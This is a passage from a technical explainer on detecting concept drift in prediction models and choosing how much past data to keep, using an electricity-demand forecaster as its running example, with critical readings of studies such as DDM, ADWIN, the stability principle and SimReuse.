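alarm: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min.

If the lowest point was an error rate of 0.10 after 900 predictions, its standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90/900) = 0.01. A warning follows when p_i + s_i reaches 0.12, and an alarm when it reaches 0.13. Because these limits apply to the sum, an error rate of about 0.12 is enough to trigger an alarm.

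After an alarm, DDM trains a new model on the observations since the warning. If the error falls back below the warning level without reaching the alarm level, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

With the heat pumps installed, 64% of forecasts for cold hours are wrong by the 3.3 MW criterion. If these cold hours come after the 900 normal predictions, DDM should give a warning after about 17 of them and an alarm after about 34. This is quick, but only the roughly 17 hours of data between the warning and the alarm are left for training the new model. DDM saves more data when the error rises slowly, because the warning then comes longer before the alarm.

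DDM detects changes more slowly after a long stable period, because p_i is an average over all predictions since the last reset. After 10,000 normal predictions instead of 900, the alarm would take about 112 cold hours, even though the limit is closer to the normal error rate. A later version, RDDM, discards old results for this reason. Another variant, EDDM, tracks the number of predictions between successive errors. This helps with gradual drift but, according to Khan and Sadaoui, makes EDDM sensitive to noise.

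Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams with three kinds of model. The benefit depended heavily on whether the model could learn the new concept. On the STAGGER stream, DDM reduced a neural network's final error rate from 35% to 0.2%. On a stream with noisy, overlapping classes, it reduced the network's error from 40% to 15%. A perceptron, which is a simple linear classifier, had an error of about 38% on that stream with or without DDM.

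They also used DDM to choose training data for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would be above or below their recent average. On the last day of the data, the resulting decision tree had an error rate of 10.4%, compared with 12.5% for a tree trained on the last year and 18.7% for one trained on all the earlier data. But a day has only 48 half-hour periods, so these rates correspond to 5, 6 and 9 mistakes. In the more informative test on the last week, the error rates were 19.9% with DDM, 24.7% with a year of data and 23.5% with all of it.

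### ADWIN's search over cuts

DDM compares the whole history with its own best point. ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, looks for a change anywhere in a window of recent errors. When a new result arrives, it does the following:

1. Add the result to the window.
2. Cut the window into an older and a newer part, and compare their average error rates. Repeat this for different positions of the cut.
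3. If the difference at any cut exceeds a threshold, report a change and drop old results from the window.
4. Repeat the search on what remains until no cut exceeds its threshold.

The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change. The user doesn't have to choose its length, only a confidence parameter δ, which limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. For parts containing n₀ and n₁ results, with n = n₀ + n₁, the threshold is

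ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where m = n₀n₁/n.

The n inside the logarithm allows for the number of possible cuts. With 500 results in each part and δ = 0.002, m is 250 and the threshold is √(ln(2,000,000)/500) ≈ 0.17. If the older half has an error rate of 10%, an alarm requires an error rate above about 27% in the newer half.

This bound is cautious because it has to hold for any independent values between 0 and 1. With error rates near 10%, a gap of 0.17 is about nine standard errors. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10% to 20%, would take about 920 new results, or over five weeks of hourly forecasts, even with 10,000 old results for comparison. Software often uses a less cautious threshold that accounts for the variance of the errors.

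A long history delays ADWIN less than DDM. With 900 normal results in the window, ADWIN should detect the heat pumps after about 26 cold hours, and with 10,000 it should take about 29. The delay barely grows because one of the splits ADWIN tests falls at the moment the heat pumps arrive, so the older results aren't averaged with the new ones.

The guarantee assumes independent results. A cold spell that the forecaster handles badly can produce a long run of errors without a lasting change.

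### Cumulative sums and recent accuracy

A *cumulative-sum* test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until their total is too large to ignore. In the form that Alencar and colleagues give, the total starts at zero and changes with each error e_t:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − δ).

Here δ is an allowance for ordinary errors, not ADWIN's confidence parameter. The test raises an alarm when g_t exceeds a threshold τ. For the town, e_t is actual demand minus forecast, the allowance is 2 MW and the threshold is 20 MW. In normal conditions, the average error is zero, so subtracting the allowance each hour tends to bring g_t back towards zero. With the heat pumps, each cold hour adds 2 MW to g_t on average, so the test raises an alarm after about 10 cold hours. A second sum with the sign of e_t reversed can detect a fall in demand.

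The *Page–Hinkley test* works similarly but compares each error with the average so far, so the user doesn't have to know the normal level in advance. It raises an alarm when the sum rises more than τ above its lowest point. A higher τ reduces false alarms but delays detection.

*STEPD* compares recent accuracy with overall accuracy. In the delayed-label survey's settings, the recent period is the last 30 predictions, and STEPD raises an alarm when a test for equal proportions gives a p-value below 0.003. If 10% of the previous 900 predictions were wrong, 9 errors in the last 30 would trigger an alarm. But 30 predictions would normally contain only about three errors, too few for the test's usual approximation to be reliable. Khan and Sadaoui describe a variant, FPDD, that switches to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, when either period contains fewer than five errors or fewer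 than five correct predictions.

### False alarms from noise and from learning

A rise in random noise can look like a broken model. Suppose the town's demand becomes more erratic, so the standard deviation of the forecast errors rises from 2 to 3 MW, but the average demand at each temperature stays the same. The share of forecasts that miss by more than 3.3 MW then rises from 10% to 27%. If this happens after 900 normal predictions, DDM would raise an alarm within about five days.

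Strictly speaking, an increase in noise alone is concept drift, because the spread of demand at a given temperature is part of P(Y|X). But a new model would predict the same averages as the old one, and would be worse at first because it had less training data. The utility can distinguish this case from the heat pump case by checking the average error, which stays at zero when only the noise increases but rises to 4 MW in cold hours with the heat pumps. If the noise comes from a faulty meter, the right response is to repair the meter.

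A model that is still learning can cause false alarms too, because ADWIN reports falls in the error rate as well as rises. If a new model gets 30% of its first 500 predictions wrong and 10% of the next 500, the gap of 0.20 exceeds the threshold of 0.17, although only the model has changed. Ignoring falls in the error rate prevents this kind of alarm.

DDM is designed for errors that become less frequent as a model sees more data from the same distribution, so it doesn't react to the improvement itself. It has a different weakness early on, when a lucky run of correct predictions can set its limits too low. Testing commonly begins after 30 predictions. If all 30 are right, p_min and s_min are both zero, and the next mistake triggers an alarm. A model with a true error rate of 10% has about a 4% chance of getting all 30 right.

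Each false alarm can lead to another, because the reset produces a new model that also has to learn. Hinder and colleagues measured how unnecessary resets affect accuracy by running three kinds of model on drift-free streams of 1,000 observations. They reset the models at intervals of 25 to 1,000 observations. More frequent resets lowered average accuracy, and a model typically needed about 200 observations to recover its full accuracy. If the town's forecaster needed as many, it would take more than a week to recover from each false alarm.

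In another experiment, they divided streams into blocks of 250 observations and controlled which kind of drift occurred between them. DDM, combined with a nearest-neighbour classifier on electricity-market data, raised alarms in an average of 5.4 out of 7 half-blocks without drift. It also raised an alarm in almost every half-block that followed a change in P(Y|X), but these alarms were of little use because there were so many false ones. Some of the alarms in the drift-free half-blocks may have been late reactions to a change in the previous half-block. The short blocks also gave the classifier little time to settle, so DDM might do better on a stream with longer stable periods.

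### When outcomes arrive late

An error-based detector can't react to a change before the first outcomes from the new concept arrive. The utility waits about a day for the outcomes of its day-ahead forecasts, but a lender may wait months to learn whether a customer has repaid a loan. In an illustration by Alencar and colleagues, a decision tree with ADWIN was 81% accurate on a stream with four abrupt changes when labels arrived promptly, and 66% when they were late. In a similar experiment, *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) found that delay prolonged the periods in which accuracy on a balanced two-class problem was below 50%, worse than random guessing.

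The main experiments in the 2026 survey tested 16 detector configurations on seven artificial streams, each with 100,000 observations and a change every 20,000. In one set of experiments, every label arrived 10,000 observations late. Most detectors found all the abrupt changes on most streams, but many also raised a lot of false alarms. On the MIXED stream, ADWIN did as well as a detector that relies on late labels can. It raised exactly four alarms for the four changes, on average 10,032 observations after each change. It therefore needed only 32 labels from the new concept on average, but half of the new concept's 20,000 observations had passed before those labels arrived.

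In the other set, 99% of the labels never arrived. The researchers report that many detectors raised hundreds of false alarms, but these counts are hard to interpret because only about 1,000 labels would have arrived during the whole stream. DDM needed at least 30 results before each alarm, so it should have raised no more than about 33, but its median count on MIXED was 378. On every stream, a detector based on the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the ranks of two samples, raised more alarms than there were labels. The experiment probably repeated tests or counted alarms when no new label had arrived, so the figures are little guide to how the detectors would perform when labels really are scarce.

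### What predictions can offer instead

*Student–teacher* detectors try to detect change without waiting for true outcomes. *STUDD* (2021) presents a method in which a second model, the student, learns to reproduce the predictions of the model in use, the teacher. The program then measures how far the two models' predictions differ on new inputs. A larger difference than usual suggests that the inputs have moved to a region where the student hasn't learned to imitate the teacher.

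At 42°C, for instance, the town's forecaster might predict 70 MW and its student 62 MW, because neither has been trained on such heat and they extrapolate differently. With the heat pumps, both models still receive ordinary winter temperatures and predict about 60 MW, so the difference between them doesn't change. As long as neither model is retrained, their disagreement depends only on the inputs, so it has the same limit as a temperature histogram. The method assumes that any important change in the relation will also change the inputs.

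Alencar and colleagues found that STUDD detected few changes. When labels arrived 10,000 observations late, the median run detected two of the four abrupt changes on one stream, one on another and none on the other five. Its average delay on those two streams was more than 10,000 observations, so it was no faster than waiting for the labels. STUDD could not realistically have detected the changes in some of the streams. Gama and colleagues describe the changes in MIXED and SINE as reversals of the classification, which no method without labels could detect if the inputs keep the same distribution.

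*Prediction uncertainty* can reveal some changes that the error rate misses. Suppose a classifier predicts whether demand will exceed 50 MW. If the probability it gives to the correct answer falls from 90% to 60%, it still makes no mistakes, but something has probably changed. PUDD, a detector from 2025, monitors prediction uncertainty to find drift before the error rate rises. Calculating the probability given to the *correct* answer requires the outcome, so this measure of uncertainty can be more sensitive than an error count but is available no sooner.

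Without outcomes, a program can only measure how confident the model is in its answer. MD3, a 2017 method, counts the observations close to the boundary between classes, where the classifier is uncertain. The survey calls this a viable way to track changes in P(Y|X) without labels, but it can only work when the change also moves inputs towards or away from the boundary. If the heat pumps raise demand from 48 to 52 MW at 9°C, a classifier that assigns a 95% probability to demand below 50 MW at that temperature will still do so, and will now usually be wrong.

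A few outcomes that arrive quickly therefore help more than any number of extra temperature readings. Suppose most meter readings take a month to arrive, but the utility can get total demand for nine cold hours immediately. If the hours are far enough apart for their errors to be nearly independent, the average error has a standard error of about 0.7 MW. The heat pumps' 4 MW is about six times that.

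## Deciding how much recent history to keep

When drift is possible, the utility has to decide how much past data to use. Old readings make an estimate less noisy, but they bias it if the town has changed since.

Suppose the utility wants to estimate the current average demand at 6 pm from one reading a day. The readings vary independently around the average with a standard deviation of 10 MW. People are moving into a new housing estate, so the average rises by 0.1 MW a day. If the utility takes the mean of the last k readings, noise adds 100/k to the mean squared error. The readings are (k − 1)/2 days old on average, so the estimate is also 0.05(k − 1) MW too low, which gives

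mean squared error = 100/k + 0.0025(k − 1)².

With five days of readings the error is about 20, nearly all of it noise. With 100 days it is 25.5, nearly all of it bias. The best window is 27 days, with a mean squared error of 5.4, or a typical error of about 2.3 MW. A different drift rate would change the answer:

| Rise in average demand per day | Best window | Error with the best window | Error with a 27-day window |
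|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 MW | 126 days | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 MW | 27 days | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 1 MW | 6 days | 22.9 | 173 |

The utility doesn't observe the drift rate, and the rate may change from month to month. If demand were certain to rise steadily, the utility could reduce the error to 3.9 by fitting a trend line to 100 readings. But a trend line would give poor estimates after a factory closure.

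Adaptive methods compare windows with one another, so they don't need to know the drift rate. If the estimates from a long window and a short one differ by more than noise would explain, the older data are probably out of date. The utility can estimate the noise from the spread of recent readings. ADWIN also adapts its window in this way, but it tests for a change in a model's error rate, while the methods below test whether older data would make the model itself worse.

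### The stability principle

Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, propose using the longest window whose solution does about as well on recent data as solutions fitted to shorter windows. They summarise the procedure as "expansion until proven guilty". It works like this:

1. Fit the model to the most recent data, then to longer and longer windows.
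2. Take the model fitted to a window of length k, and test it on the data in each shorter window i.
3. Reject window k if, on any of these shorter windows, its model does worse than the model fitted to that window by more than a threshold.
4. Use the longest window that passes.

Let f_i(θ) be the average loss of a solution θ over the last i periods, and θ_k the solution that minimises the average loss over the last k. Window k passes if

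f_i(θ_k) − f_i(θ_i) ≤ τ_i for every i < k.

The left side is never negative, because θ_i is by definition the best solution for window i. The threshold τ_i is larger for shorter windows, which are noisier.

For an average judged by squared error, the left side is the squared difference between the two windows' averages. Suppose a factory closed 14 days ago, cutting the true average from 50 to 38 MW. The last 7, 14, 28 and 56 readings have averages of 39, 37, 44 and 47 MW. A simple threshold allows a difference of two standard errors, which here gives τ_i = 400/i. The 28-day window passes the test against the 7-day window, since (44 − 39)² = 25 is below 57. It fails against the 14-day window, since (44 − 37)² = 49 is above 29. The 56-day window also fails, so the utility uses 14 days. A long window has to pass against every shorter one because the shortest may be too noisy to reveal a change,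 as the last seven readings were here.

The rule responds faster to large changes than to small ones. After a long stable history, it needs about 3 days of new readings to reject the old data if the drop is 12 MW, but about 45 days if the drop is 3 MW. In the 3 MW case, keeping the old data is the right choice for the first 11 days, because the average of so few new readings has a typical error of more than 3 MW. The rule waits beyond that to avoid discarding good data by mistake.

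The rule compares losses, so it should not drop older data after a harmless drift, such as a hot summer with temperatures that the forecaster already handles well.

Checking every possible window would take a lot of computation. Huang and Wang's faster version tries only windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 periods and so on. It discards all data from before the window it chooses, so the next window can be at most one period longer. If a few odd readings wrongly cut the window from 200 days to 5, it needs at least another 195 days to grow back.

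Huang and Wang tested the adaptive rule on daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria from 2016 to 2020. A linear regression predicted each day's demand from the same day's minimum and maximum temperature, rainfall and sunshine. They compared the adaptive rule with seven fixed windows, ranging from one day to the whole period. The best fixed window was 30 days, and the adaptive rule performed about as well without being given that length.

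The short window doesn't necessarily mean that Victoria's demand was changing quickly. A straight line fits the curved relation between temperature and demand better over a month than over a year, because temperatures vary less within a month. A model that could fit the curve might have benefited from a much longer window.

A second test used weekly emergency-department visits for vomiting in New York City to decide how many nurses to schedule. Understaffing cost more than overstaffing. The adaptive rule's cost was 3% to 64% lower than that of each of the seven fixed windows.

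### Estimating bias from disagreement

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use a related rule that estimates the bias of each window directly. Let m_k be the average over the last k periods and s_k an allowance for its noise. The estimated bias of window k is

b_k = the largest value of |m_k − m_i| − (s_k + s_i) over all i ≤ k, or zero if none is positive.

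The subtraction removes the disagreement that noise could explain, and the rule attributes the rest to drift. It then chooses the window with the smallest b_k + s_k. Here is the calculation for the factory closure, with an allowance of one standard error, 10/√k:

| Window | Average | Noise allowance | Estimated bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 39 MW | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 14 days | 37 MW | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
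| 28 days | 44 MW | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 56 days | 47 MW | 1.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 |

The rule selects 14 days, as the stability principle did, but the result depends on the allowance. Han and colleagues used a setting equivalent to about 2.4 standard errors in their experiments. With that allowance, the estimated bias of the 56-day window falls to 0.2 and its total to 3.5, the lowest of the four, so the rule would select 56 days and overestimate current demand by 9 MW.

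The same method can compare two forecasters. The utility averages the daily difference between their losses instead of averaging demand. An unusual cold snap may make both forecasters less accurate, but much of that effect cancels in the difference. The comparison can therefore be more precise than separate estimates of each forecaster's accuracy.

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) applies the idea to prediction intervals. Suppose that over a long history, 90% of the utility's outcomes fell within 3.3 MW of the forecast, but only 73% of last month's did. The long window then gives intervals that are too narrow. The method subtracts the part of this shortfall that noise could explain and uses the rest to estimate the long window's bias.

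### What the guarantees assume and promise

For the stability principle, Huang and Wang assume that data from different periods are independent and that the loss function is well behaved. The thresholds must also be high enough to account for the noise. Their guarantee concerns the total *excess loss*, the loss beyond that of the best possible solution in each period. The guarantee depends on how many nearly stable segments the stream contains. A segment is nearly stable if the best solution moves by no more than the noise in an estimate from that segment.

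With the housing estate, demand rises by 0.1 MW a day. Ignoring constants, a nearly stable segment of k days must satisfy 0.1k ≤ 10/√k, so it can last up to about 21 days, and a year contains about 17 segments. If demand instead alternated daily between 50 and 50.1 MW, the daily changes would add up to the same total over the year, but the whole year would be one segment.

For loss functions with a clear minimum, such as squared error in a suitable regression, the total excess loss is at most roughly proportional to

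J(d/B + 1),

where J is the number of segments, d the number of parameters and B the number of observations per period. Huang and Wang prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case, even if it knows J. The bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the utility can't use it to predict its error in megawatts.

The rule based on disagreement has a guarantee for a single point in time. If the losses are independent and bounded, the estimate's error is likely to be at most about three times the smallest bias-plus-noise limit that any window offers. In the factory example with the larger allowance, the best window has a limit of 6.5 MW, so the guarantee allows an error of up to about 20 MW. The 9 MW error from choosing 56 days is well within that range. For a steadily drifting average, the rule also achieves the best possible rate of error without knowing the speed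 of the drift.

Daily demand readings aren't independent, so these thresholds, like the earlier alarm thresholds, are too low. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive days, the threshold for the 14-day window should be about 86 instead of 29, and the 28-day window would pass. A utility that ignores this dependence will discard useful data too often.

### Choosing between models in 2024

Han and colleagues tested their model-selection method on artificial data, scientific papers and apartment sales. They trained candidate models on the last 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 periods, then used separate validation data to choose among them. Their method chose how much validation data to use for each comparison, while the alternatives always used a fixed number of periods.

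On artificial data with a constant average, large validation windows worked best and the adaptive method did almost as well. When the average changed often and the noise was low, the adaptive method beat every fixed window. With ten times the noise variance, the changes were harder to detect and longer windows became more competitive.

The second test estimated the share of machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv that concerned deep learning, over 200 weeks from March 2020. Each week supplied only 15 papers for training and 5 for validation. The third predicted apartment prices in Dubai from 211,432 sales over 192 months. The candidates were two kinds of tree-based model, each trained on five different windows. The table gives the average squared errors for both tests:

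| Validation window | arXiv, in weeks (error × 1,000) | Dubai, in months (error in log price) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The best window was medium-sized for the slowly changing arXiv data and short for Dubai, where prices moved more abruptly. The adaptive method avoided the worst choices on both datasets, but its error was about 40% above the best window's on arXiv and 3% above it in Dubai. A fixed window of 16 periods matched the adaptive method on both. An operator would have had no reason to choose 16 in advance, but the results suggest comparing any adaptive rule with a moderate fixed window before adopting it.

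### Forecasting financial risk

The stability principle needs a threshold, and Huang and Wang's theory doesn't give its exact value. In their four experiments, they multiplied the theoretical formula by constants from 0.3 to 10, although the constants aren't directly comparable because the losses have different units. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) instead calculates the threshold from the data using a *bootstrap*, which estimates noise by resampling.

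For each shorter window, the program draws a new sample of the same size from that window's observations, with replacement. It fits a new solution to this sample and measures how much worse it does than the original solution on the window's actual observations. After hundreds of repetitions, it sets the threshold at the value that 90% of these differences fall below. For the town's 14-day average, this would give a threshold of about 19. If the observations depend on one another, the program resamples short blocks of consecutive days to keep some of their order.

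Li and colleagues forecast two measures of financial risk. *Value-at-risk* is a loss that an investor should exceed only rarely, for example on 5% of days. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss on those days. Both measures depend on rare events, so a short window of data contains little information about them, but a long window may reflect market conditions that have since changed.

In a simulation of 2,000 values drawn from a normal distribution whose mean jumped halfway through, the bootstrap method's mean squared error for value-at-risk was 0.019, compared with 0.028 for the best fixed window and 0.072 for the original stability rule. The original rule used a constant from Huang and Wang's earlier experiments, so a poorly suited threshold may explain part of its larger error. When the mean drifted randomly in small steps, a fixed window of 250 observations did slightly better than the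 bootstrap method.

They then made daily forecasts for the S&P 500 share index from December 2006 to October 2025. The table shows the average forecast loss, multiplied by 100:

| Period | Bootstrap rule | Original stability rule | 250 days | 500 days | 750 days | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 2.26 | 2.31 | 2.36 | 2.41 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 3.83 | 4.04 | 4.18 |
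| COVID-19 | 4.05 | 3.88 | 4.18 | 4.11 | 4.22 | 4.14 |
| 2025 US tariffs | 2.31 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 2.33 |

Over the whole period, the bootstrap rule's loss was 4% lower than the best fixed window's. The original rule did better during the 2008 crisis and COVID-19, when its risk forecasts rose more sharply. These sharp rises improved the forecasts during both crises, though Li and colleagues regard the rises as an overreaction to temporary shocks.

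### Choosing the model and the window together

The best window also depends on the model. A complex model can capture more detail but needs more data, so it has to rely on older observations. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's error into three parts: its inability to represent the true relation, noise from limited data, and bias from drift. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, the best window is proportional to η^(−1/2) for a linear model and η^(−3/5) for a more flexible one, where η is the drift per period. With η = 0.0001 and constants ignored, the windows are 100 and about 250 periods. The flexible model is better only if the linear model misses enough of the true relation to justify using the older data.

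Capponi and colleagues therefore choose the model and its training window together. They train many combinations and compare them in a tournament, using the rule based on disagreement to decide how much validation data to use in each comparison. They tested the method on the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016, with 129 predictors. The candidates were random forests and three kinds of linear model, trained on windows ranging from one month to all available history.

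R² here measures accuracy as the reduction in squared error compared with always forecasting a return of zero. The adaptive method had an average R² of 0.049, compared with 0.022, 0.041 and 0.043 for fixed validation windows of 32 months, 128 months and all available history. In a simulated investment strategy, the adaptive method had a monthly Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, of 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the best fixed window.

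The adaptive method clearly beat the best fixed window in only one of the three recessions, although Capponi and colleagues say its gains were concentrated in recessions. In the 1990 recession, its R² was 0.027, compared with 0.009 for the best fixed window and −0.031 for the two longer ones. In the 2001 and 2008 recessions, its advantage over the best fixed window was only 0.002. The 1990 result covers just five months, so it is weak evidence about how the method would perform in the next crisis.

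They also tested a model that assumed the market switched between two states, each with its own linear relation. Its R² over the whole period was −0.026, worse than always forecasting zero. Modelling drift explicitly can reduce the amount of data needed if the assumed pattern is right, but this model had many parameters to estimate and little data to learn from early in the period.

### Why the window can't skip the summer

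All of these rules keep an unbroken stretch of data that ends at the present, so they can't leave out the last six months and use the winter before. Suppose demand at 6 pm averages 58 MW in winter and 44 MW in summer, and the utility has ten readings from the new winter. Their average has a typical error of 3.2 MW. If nothing else has changed, adding 90 readings from last winter would reduce this to 1.0 MW. But a window that reaches back to those readings also includes 183 summer days, which would pull the average to 49 MW, or 9 MW too low. Using the stability principle, the utility would rightly reject that window and be left with only the ten new readings.

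The problem is smaller if the forecaster has temperature as an input and can learn the full curve. Summer data then don't distort its winter forecasts, so the window can extend across the summer. But the faster version of the stability principle may already have deleted last winter's data during an earlier change.

Capponi and colleagues point out that in financial data, too, an earlier crisis may resemble the current one more closely than the months just before it. This could explain why the 750-day window did best in the 2025 tariff episode, since it reached back to the turbulent market of 2022. But a window long enough to include such a period also includes everything since. Han and colleagues list seasonal patterns and the use of more distant data as open problems for their method. To use last winter without the summer, the utility would have to store that winter's data or model separately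 and recognise when it applies again.

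## Bringing back a stored model when its data distribution returns

A program can recognise that last winter's conditions have returned by comparing new data with old. At the end of each period, it stores the model along with a summary of the model's training data, such as a histogram or a sample. When a new period begins, it measures the distance between the new data and each stored summary. If the closest summary is within a set limit, the program reuses its model. If not, it trains a new one.

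Suppose the utility has models from January, April and July, and early October's temperatures are 9, 1 and 7°C away from those months' temperatures in Wasserstein distance. With a limit of 2°C, it would use April's model. If it had never stored April, the closest summary would be July's, 7°C away, so it would train a new model.

A program that has to relearn a returning concept wastes computing time and predicts less accurately until it finishes (Suárez-Cetrulo, Quintana and Cervantes, 2023, *A survey on machine learning for recurring concept drifting data streams*). If the summaries contain only inputs, a program with stored models can also choose one before the first outcomes of the new period arrive.

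### Detect, Match and Mine

Tao and Özsu (2009), in *Mining data streams with periodically changing distributions*, proposed a method of this kind called Detect, Match and Mine. "Mining" can be any analysis of the data, such as grouping similar observations or finding items that often occur together. The method works like this:

1. Keep a representative sample of the current distribution, and collect new observations in a second window.
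2. When the second window is full, measure its distance from the sample. If the distance is within a limit δ, use the new observations to improve the sample, then empty the window.
3. If the distance exceeds δ, report a change and compare the new data with every stored sample.
4. If a stored sample is within δ, reuse the results stored with it. Otherwise, analyse the new data.
5. Decide whether to store the distribution that has just ended.

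The second step matters because the first observations after a change may not be typical of the new distribution, especially if the change is slow. The program merges the sample with the new observations and estimates a smooth density curve for the combined data. It divides the area under the curve into equal parts and draws about the same number of observations from each part. The sample stays the same size but represents the distribution better over time. After a change, the user can match the first window immediately or wait for a better sample.

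Because memory is limited, the program ranks distributions by four criteria: how often they have occurred, how long they lasted, how much they differ from the other stored distributions, and how accurate their results were. A heatwave would rank low on the first two and high on the third. Tao and Özsu don't specify how to weigh the criteria when they conflict.

They tested the method on 11.8 million sea-surface temperature readings, in which they had identified 3,244 changes by eye. The program stored up to 100 distributions, each as a sample of 300 readings. With δ at 5%, it matched new data to a stored distribution 477 times, and the total running time for a decision-tree analysis fell by 31%.

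The matches probably don't explain the whole saving, because 477 is only 15% of the changes. The program also missed 28% of the changes, and it would have saved time by doing no new analysis after those. The limit had a large effect on the results:

| Limit δ | Changes detected | Alarms that were correct | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88% | 75% | 208 |
| 5% | 72% | 89% | 477 |
| 10% | 66% | 97% | 541 |
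| 15% | 61% | 100% | 669 |

These figures don't measure how many matches were good. Tao and Özsu didn't test the accuracy of reused results, arguing that similar distributions should give similar results. That is reasonable when the result describes the matched data, such as a grouping of temperatures. But a demand forecaster also depends on how demand responds to temperature, which can't be determined from the temperatures alone.

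### SimReuse

Majidi, Khomh and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps*, present SimReuse, a tool that chooses a model before the new period begins. It divides a series into segments of equal length, then does the following for each new segment:

1. Forecast the segment's outcomes, either by exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, or by copying the outcomes of the last segment.
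2. Compare the forecast distribution with the outcomes of each past segment, using the Wasserstein distance or total variation.
3. If the last segment is the closest, train a new model on it. Otherwise, reuse the model from the closest segment.

SimReuse therefore matches outcomes, whereas a comparison of temperatures matches inputs.

The copying option assumes that the coming month will look exactly like the last one. That makes the last month a perfect match, so the program should always train a new model on it. SimReuse still reused older models with this option, so it must have left the last month out of the comparison. The paper gives no reason to expect an older model to do better than one trained on the last month.

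The rule also sets no maximum distance for reusing a model. The researchers state that SimReuse trains a new model when nothing similar exists in the past, but the rule does this only if the last segment is the closest. Suppose the program forecasts a record average demand of 70 MW for the coming month. Last month averaged 57 MW, and a month two years ago averaged 58 MW. If the histograms otherwise have the same shape, SimReuse would bring back the two-year-old model, even though its data are 12 MW away.

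In the first version, from December 2024, Majidi and colleagues used 31-day segments of four series: electricity prices in New South Wales, electricity consumption in Zurich, the oil temperature of a transformer, and air temperature in Germany. In a May 2025 revision, they added the Indian share index NIFTY-50 and set the segment length for each series by looking for repeating cycles. The lengths ranged from 7 days for the oil temperature to 258 days for the share index.

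The table shows mean squared errors for random forests, multiplied by 10,000, with outcomes rescaled to between 0 and 1. The ranges cover the four combinations of forecasting method and distance formula. The figures below include decimal points that are missing from the first version's tables, placed to match its text.

| Series | First version: never updated / regular retraining / reuse | Revision: never updated / regular retraining / reuse |
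|---|---|---|
| New South Wales prices | 15 / 8.1 / 9.9–11 | 17 / 9.7 / 3.8–9.7 |
| Zurich consumption | 96 / 65 / 86–170 | 95 / 63 / 58–77 |
| Transformer oil | 790 / 71 / 73–88 | 1,200 / 55 / 42–620 |
| German weather | 100 / 1.3 / 1.4–3.9 | 120 / 2.3 / 1.2–28 |
| NIFTY-50 | not included | 33 / 15 / 20–36 |

Reuse was usually much better than never updating the model. The first version did worse than regular retraining in 31 of 32 comparisons, across random forests and a second type of model, and equally well in the other. The revision had mixed results. With random forests, reuse had a lower error than retraining in 8 of 20 comparisons and a higher error in 11.

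The settings mattered a lot in the revision, although Majidi and colleagues report that they had no significant effect. With copying, reuse beat retraining on four of the five series when the distance was Wasserstein, but with total variation its error on the transformer data was 11 times that of retraining. An operator wouldn't know in advance which setting to choose.

The Zurich series shows how a match can go wrong. The first version of the program forecast consumption with exponential smoothing and matched October, November and December 2020 with June. It followed chains of closest matches back to the oldest model. June's closest match was April, so the program would have used a model from the spring lockdown for the end of the year. Its error over all months with reused models was 160–170, compared with 96 for a model trained on January and early February and never updated. Poor forecasts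 of the coming months may also have contributed to the error.

Chains of matches are risky because small differences add up. If each month's average demand differs from its match's by 3 MW, two links can lead to a model trained on data whose average demand differs by 6 MW. The revision trains a new model on the matched segment instead of following the chain to the oldest model.

### Was reuse as accurate as retraining?

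Majidi and colleagues conclude that reuse and regular retraining perform comparably because a Mann–Whitney test found no significant difference between the two methods' errors (p = 0.945 in the revision). This test ranks all the errors together and measures whether one method's ranks tend to be higher. It doesn't account for which errors come from the same series, so large differences between series can hide a consistent difference between methods.

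Suppose retraining has errors of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on four series, and reuse has errors of 1.3, 13, 130 and 1,300. Reuse is 30% worse every time, yet the test gives a p-value of 0.69 because the two sets of ranks are interleaved. In the first version, reuse likewise had a higher error than retraining in all 16 comparisons with random forests, but the p-value calculated from the published errors is 0.072. The revision's test is even harder to interpret because it ranks squared and absolute errors together.

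A better analysis would compare the two methods on the same segments. To show that they are about equally accurate, it would have to set a tolerance, such as 5% more error, and use enough data to rule out a larger difference. In the first version, the Zurich series had only 12 segments, and SimReuse avoided retraining in at most six of them.

The Zurich and German series also cover only one year, so they can be used to test March's model in November but not last winter's model this winter, which is the test the utility needs.

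### Where the savings came from

The first version of SimReuse reportedly cut computing time and cost to one fifteenth of what regular retraining required. But most of the retraining time that Majidi and colleagues counted was spent searching for the best segment length among seven options from 5 to 90 days. Without the search, retraining took only 1.4 to 4.8 times as long as reuse. The researchers also used the search to help choose SimReuse's 31-day segments, but they counted its time only toward retraining.

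The revision reports a reduction to one eighth, again including the search. SimReuse avoided 26–61% of the retrainings, depending on the series and settings. If every retraining takes equally long, avoiding 61% of them cuts training time by a factor of at most 2.6, so something else must account for the rest of the reduction.

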